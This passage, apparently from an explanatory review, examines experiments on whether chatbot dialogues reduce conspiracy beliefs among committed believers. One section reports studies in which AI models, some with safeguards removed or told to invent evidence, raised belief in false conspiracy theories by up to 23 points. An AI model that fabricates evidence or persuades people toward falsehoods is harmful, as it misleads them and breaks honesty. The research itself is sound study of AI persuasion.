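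These experiments also didn't test long-held commitments. Costello and colleagues suggest that the beliefs may not yet have "hardened." Their follow-ups asked about other conspiracy theories, so we don't know how long the change in belief about the focal one lasted.

Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police charged another man with trying to assassinate him. Among the 270 original believers who returned, those who'd had the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the new event would be hidden from most people. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper describes them as "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about it. That slightly overstates the effect, because halving the odds of a common belief reduces its probability by less than half. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a mass shooting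 at a church in Michigan.

### Evidence from outside the original team

The data problems in the 2024 paper make independent replications especially valuable. Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced its results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. For now, these experiments support only the average effect, because there doesn't seem to be a paper showing how many people took part, how large the effects were, or whether committed believers changed their beliefs less.

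A University of Maryland master's thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), appears to have found otherwise. Conway recruited Trump supporters who thought fraud had affected the 2020 result. Fifteen discussed this belief with ChatGPT 4o over three rounds, and ten discussed the best genre of music instead. The median change in confidence was zero in both groups. In the election group, average confidence went from 81.67 to 81.87, and nobody gave up the belief entirely. Conway also asked how strongly people held the belief, meaning how personally significant and ingrained it was, and that average didn't change either.

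But 15 people are too few to estimate the average change precisely. Individual changes ranged from a fall of 40 points to a rise of 20, so a rough 95% interval for the average runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 8. That is hard to reconcile with an effect of 12 points, but it is compatible with the 3 or 4 points that Hopkins and colleagues found among Republicans, or with the 5.84 points at the highest importance rating in 2024.

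Conway also used a different treatment, telling the model to encourage reflection and avoid direct confrontation, often by asking open-ended questions. One participant complained that "AI never gave me any facts to review and ponder." Another felt that the AI's arguments had supported the case for fraud. So the thesis gives good reason to think a chatbot can fail with politically committed people, but it's a poor test of whether they resist good evidence.

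All the experiments with published details recruited people in the United States, where election fraud in particular has a partisan meaning that it may not have elsewhere. Rabb and colleagues list testing in other countries as future research.

### What happened on the public website

Costello and colleagues also put a debunking AI on a website, DebunkBot, where anyone can argue with it. The site had more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months, though most didn't finish a conversation. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) examined the ratings of visitors who finished and let researchers use their data. Of these, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% didn't change, and 17% became more certain.

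There was no control group, so these percentages don't measure the effect of the AI. The visitors were also unusual. About 68% leaned Democratic and only 11.5% Republican, and more of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Many had presumably come because they'd read about the research. The site invited them to test their beliefs against an AI, which may have encouraged some to treat the conversation as a contest.

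The most common pattern was to start at 100 and stay there, as 9% of users did. These users could be committed believers whom evidence doesn't persuade, or they could be joking, since over 1,000 visitors named the flat Earth as their theory. Dollman suspects that many of those who gave extreme answers were trolling or didn't understand what 100% certainty means. Visitors also rated how important their theory was to them, which might eventually help to separate the two groups, but Dollman left the question of whose beliefs changed most for later work.

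## Was it the evidence that changed minds, and whom did the studies miss?

A debunking dialogue contains more than evidence. The AI is polite, writes at length and may seem impartial. Participants also have to explain why they believe their theory, in a survey by researchers who evidently think it's false. Any of this could lower how strongly participants say they believe it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand inferred from their 2024 results that committed believers respond to good evidence, but that inference holds only if the evidence caused most of the drop in belief.

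### Taking the dialogue apart

In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the dialogue at a time, randomly assigning 1,290 believers to eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4. (In an earlier version of the paper, Costello and colleagues gave the number as 1,297.)

| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing (close to the 2024 dialogue) | 10.9 points |
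| Just-the-Facts | The AI's instructions were to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Concise | The AI's instructions were to be brief, which halved its word count | 13.8 points |
| Overt | Participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Adversarial | The researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Abstracted Summary | The statement that participants rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 points |
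| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated their belief before elaborating on their evidence | 10.3 points |
| No Facts | The AI's instructions were to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the baseline, by about 7 points after adjustment for starting belief (interval 2.8 to 11.4). The AI still told these participants that their theory was false, but then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of the conversations, it asked them in its first message to think about the people affected, such as the victims of September 11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

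The earlier abstract called the No Facts result a "null effect", but the November 2026 version reports a small, statistically significant fall in belief (interval 1.4 to 6.3 points). This experiment had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, but belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group of the later GPT-5.2 experiment, so the dialogue without facts probably accounts for only 2 or 3 points of the fall.

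The GPT-5.2 experiment also tested a single tailored message with no conversation. The message had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect, so the AI doesn't need to build a relationship with people or wear them down to persuade them.

There are two reasons for caution. Each comparison with the baseline could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so politeness or length might still matter a little. Besides removing facts, the No Facts version added a reminder about the victims, which might annoy a person who thinks the government killed them. Costello and colleagues found that storytelling and appeals to empathy had little relation to belief change once they accounted for the use of facts, but that analysis is correlational. Even so, the best explanation of the results is that evidence and argument caused most of the change in belief.

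This conclusion is about believers in general. The 8-point fall among people who cared a lot about their theory is an average over the seven versions that used evidence, and the paper compares those versions with No Facts only for participants as a whole. If such people were equally common in the No Facts group, it would have contained only about 35 of them, too few for a useful comparison. We can therefore only assume that evidence was also what changed committed believers' minds.

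Another result fits the evidence explanation less well. If believers had lacked good counterarguments, one might expect the dialogue to have less effect on people who had already heard many. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the number they had heard made no detectable difference (p = .617), but the effect was smaller among people who said those counterarguments were weak (p = .017). Costello and colleagues suggest that having the right evidence matters, rather than the amount. But people protecting a belief would also call the arguments against it weak.

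### Does it matter who seems to be talking?

People might defer to a machine because they think it's impartial, or find it less embarrassing to lose an argument to software. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by having 955 people talk with GPT-4o. Some knew they were talking to an AI, and the others thought they were talking to an "expert". About half discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed another belief that experts reject. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and it made no detectable difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or an expert.

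The word "expert" was rather vague. In comments afterward, 45% of that group clearly thought their partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. But the result was the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected debunking to work better when the chatbot was labeled as an AI, but it worked less well. They recruited people in the US and UK who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. In the final sample of 554, some discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4, while a control group discussed the fire department. Compared with the control chat, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought their partner was a journalist,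 a communication student or a trainee social worker.

The true difference between the human-label and AI-label groups may be smaller. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, an exclusion that could only apply to the human-label group. If they had kept these people and none had changed their ratings, the average fall in that group would have been about 8.8 points instead of 12.9, compared with 7.1 in the AI-label group.

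People who thought they were talking to a human changed their beliefs at least as much as those who thought they were talking to an AI, so deference to AI can't be the main explanation. Charm is also an unlikely explanation, because the prompt that gave the messages their human tone, whether they were labeled as human or AI, forbade compliments and expressions of sympathy for the participant's views. The prompt is included in the supplement to the preprint *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*.

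Ballot and colleagues also doubt that the 2024 participants cared much about their topics, because the most common one was the Kennedy assassination. They think beliefs about health are more personal and therefore harder to change. But they didn't measure personal relevance. They also used a screening prompt that classified the claim that COVID-19 came from a lab as a conspiracy theory. The origin of the virus is still disputed, so some participants may have had decent reasons for not changing their minds.

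Distrust of the messenger can weaken a correction, however. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest warning reduced the correction by 28% (interval 16% to 40%), and people who read it wrote more and argued more. This looks like motivated reasoning, although discounting a biased source can also be sensible. Most of the correction remained despite the warning, and none of these beliefs were conspiracy theories.

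### Would a false argument have worked as well?

People can respond to evidence without being good judges of it. They might change their minds whenever someone offers specific claims that seem relevant, whether or not those claims are true.

The 2024 experiment seems to suggest that people are more discerning than this. Costello and colleagues found that the dialogue lowered belief in false theories but not in real conspiracies such as MKULTRA, and the two effects differed by 20.57 points (interval 8.00 to 33.14; original figures). But fewer than 30 people had named a real conspiracy, split between the debunking and control groups. GPT-4 Turbo may also have confirmed that these conspiracies happened. The difference would then come from what the AI wrote and wouldn't show whether people can resist a bad argument.

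A better test is to have an AI argue for falsehoods, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

With a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o had about the same effects. When its instructions required accurate arguments, it lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. The increase was smaller partly because the AI failed to argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead.

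In the fourth experiment, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

People moved about as readily toward a false theory as away from one. Belief rose when the AI argued for the theory, even in the conversations with the most accurate claims, because true claims can be selected to suggest a false conclusion. The one sign of an advantage for the truth came from the first experiment, where 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

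These experiments can't show how committed believers would respond, because the researchers kept only people with starting ratings between 25 and 75. Someone in the middle of the scale has room to move in both directions and probably has little invested in the answer. Costello and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether an AI could entrench existing believers. The experiments do show that a fall in belief doesn't by itself show that someone weighed the evidence well.

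### Reflection without new facts

Evidence might matter less than it seems if people also give up some of their belief without hearing new facts. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested street epistemology, a method that asks people how they came to a belief instead of arguing with them. One group talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons and then their doubts. Without AI, a second group wrote down their reservations about a conspiracy theory, and a third wrote down their reasons for believing it. Belief fell significantly in all three groups, with no significant differences between them.

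Every participant did some kind of reflection, so there is no untreated group for comparison. Participants also had to rate a theory at least 6 out of 10 to qualify, so regression to the mean would lower the second rating. A fourth group reflected on ordinary claims about food, and their agreement fell by about as much. Reflection may weaken beliefs of every kind, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

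Reflecting on their reasons doesn't explain why the treatment group's belief fell more in the 2024 study, because the control group had also written out its reasons. In the Belief-First Rating version in *Just the Facts*, people first rated their belief before writing out their evidence. If the writing itself had lowered belief, their ratings should have fallen more than the baseline group's, but they didn't.

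Meyer and colleagues found no significant change among the most conspiracy-minded third of participants, or among those who said it was "extremely important" that their view was accurate. The chatbot offered no evidence, so this result could fit the view that evidence changes minds as well as the needs-based account. The researchers also suspect that the question about accuracy really measured how confident people were.

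### How the needs-based account can reply

A defender of the needs-based account can accept most of these results. The effect was smaller among people who cared more about their theory, although the difference was significant only in 2024. Most people also kept believing. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, only 23% of those who began above the midpoint ended below it after the debunking dialogue.

The conversations were also private, so a believer could lower a rating by 15 points without any friend finding out. Doing so posed little threat to the social needs that a theory might serve. And needs may matter most at stages the experiments didn't cover, such as when someone first takes up a theory or decides whether to look for a correction.

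In 2024, Costello and colleagues accepted that psychological needs might play some role in forming and maintaining conspiracy beliefs, but argued that evidence can still change those beliefs once people hold them. The AI mostly offered facts and alternative explanations and made little attempt to satisfy psychological needs. If a need had been sustaining a belief, that need should have remained after the conversation, yet belief fell and stayed lower for two months.

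This is a good argument against the view that evidence can't move committed believers. It's less effective against the weaker view that psychological needs make them harder to move, because a partial change of mind is consistent with that view too. Someone whose belief falls from 80 to 66 out of 100, roughly the average change in the GPT-5.2 experiment, goes from odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the theory to about 2 to 1. They might reasonably stop there because they have heard only one side of the argument for a few minutes, or they might stop because they need to keep believing the theory.

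Boissin, who led the experiment on AI and expert labels, also treats the question as open. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that some beliefs may rest on factual misunderstandings while others are tied more strongly to identity or group loyalty. The team planned further experiments to find out how much people are responding to the evidence and how much they are defending an identity.

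### Were participants just being agreeable?

Some participants may have lowered their ratings to please the researchers or to avoid looking foolish, which psychologists call a demand effect.

The 2024 effect lasted two months and extended to things the AI hadn't discussed, which is some evidence against this explanation. Costello and colleagues reported that general conspiracism fell by 3.05 points in the debunking group of Study 1 and rose by 1.64 in the control group (original figures). In Study 2, the dialogue made people more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. It didn't significantly reduce their willingness to join a protest in support of it, but few had been willing before the dialogue. All of these results come from survey questions asked by the same researchers, though, and someone who had guessed the purpose could have answered consistently throughout.

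The No Facts version is a better test of demand effects. The AI still openly disagreed with participants and tried to change their minds, so they had much the same reason to be agreeable, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. In Rabb and colleagues' experiment on antisemitic theories, a message that only condemned the belief lowered it by about 4 points. Although the two designs are quite different, both suggest that demand effects account for at most about 4 points.

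That is a small part of the average effect in most of these experiments, but it would be a large part of the 5.84-point effect originally reported in 2024 for people who gave the highest importance rating. Committed believers may be less eager than others to please researchers, in which case demand effects would explain less of their change, but no experiment has measured this. The 9.8-point effect at high importance in the GPT-5.2 experiment is more reassuring, because subtracting 4 points would still leave 5.8.

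### The people who never took part

Most participants were online panel members who answer surveys for money and hadn't signed up to have their beliefs challenged. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues note that people enrolled without knowing the study was about conspiracy theories, and that few left when they found out. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 18 of the 354 believers assigned to the full dialogue dropped out, compared with 5 of 208 in the control group. Even if none of the dropouts had changed their minds, the effect would have been 12.5 points.

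The bigger problem is that some people never join such panels. Someone who organizes 9/11 Truth meetings and thinks universities are part of the cover-up is unlikely to fill in academic surveys. In 2024, Costello and colleagues said they did not yet know whether the dialogues would work on people active in conspiracy groups or events. They also doubted that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot.

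No published experiment seems to have recruited participants through conspiracy groups or tried to reach people who refuse to talk to an AI. Ballot and colleagues came closer than most by looking for people opposed to the COVID-19 vaccine, but accepted only those who had used chatbots before. The GPT-5.2 experiment included people whose friends and family mostly shared their theory, and the dialogue worked on them too. But an active member of a movement would return after the conversation to people who have an answer ready for every point the AI made.

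The results on single messages and human labels suggest that a friend could deliver a tailored argument, written with an AI's help, to someone who won't talk to an AI. This might work nearly as well as a full dialogue, but nobody has yet tested it on people who refuse to talk to an AI.
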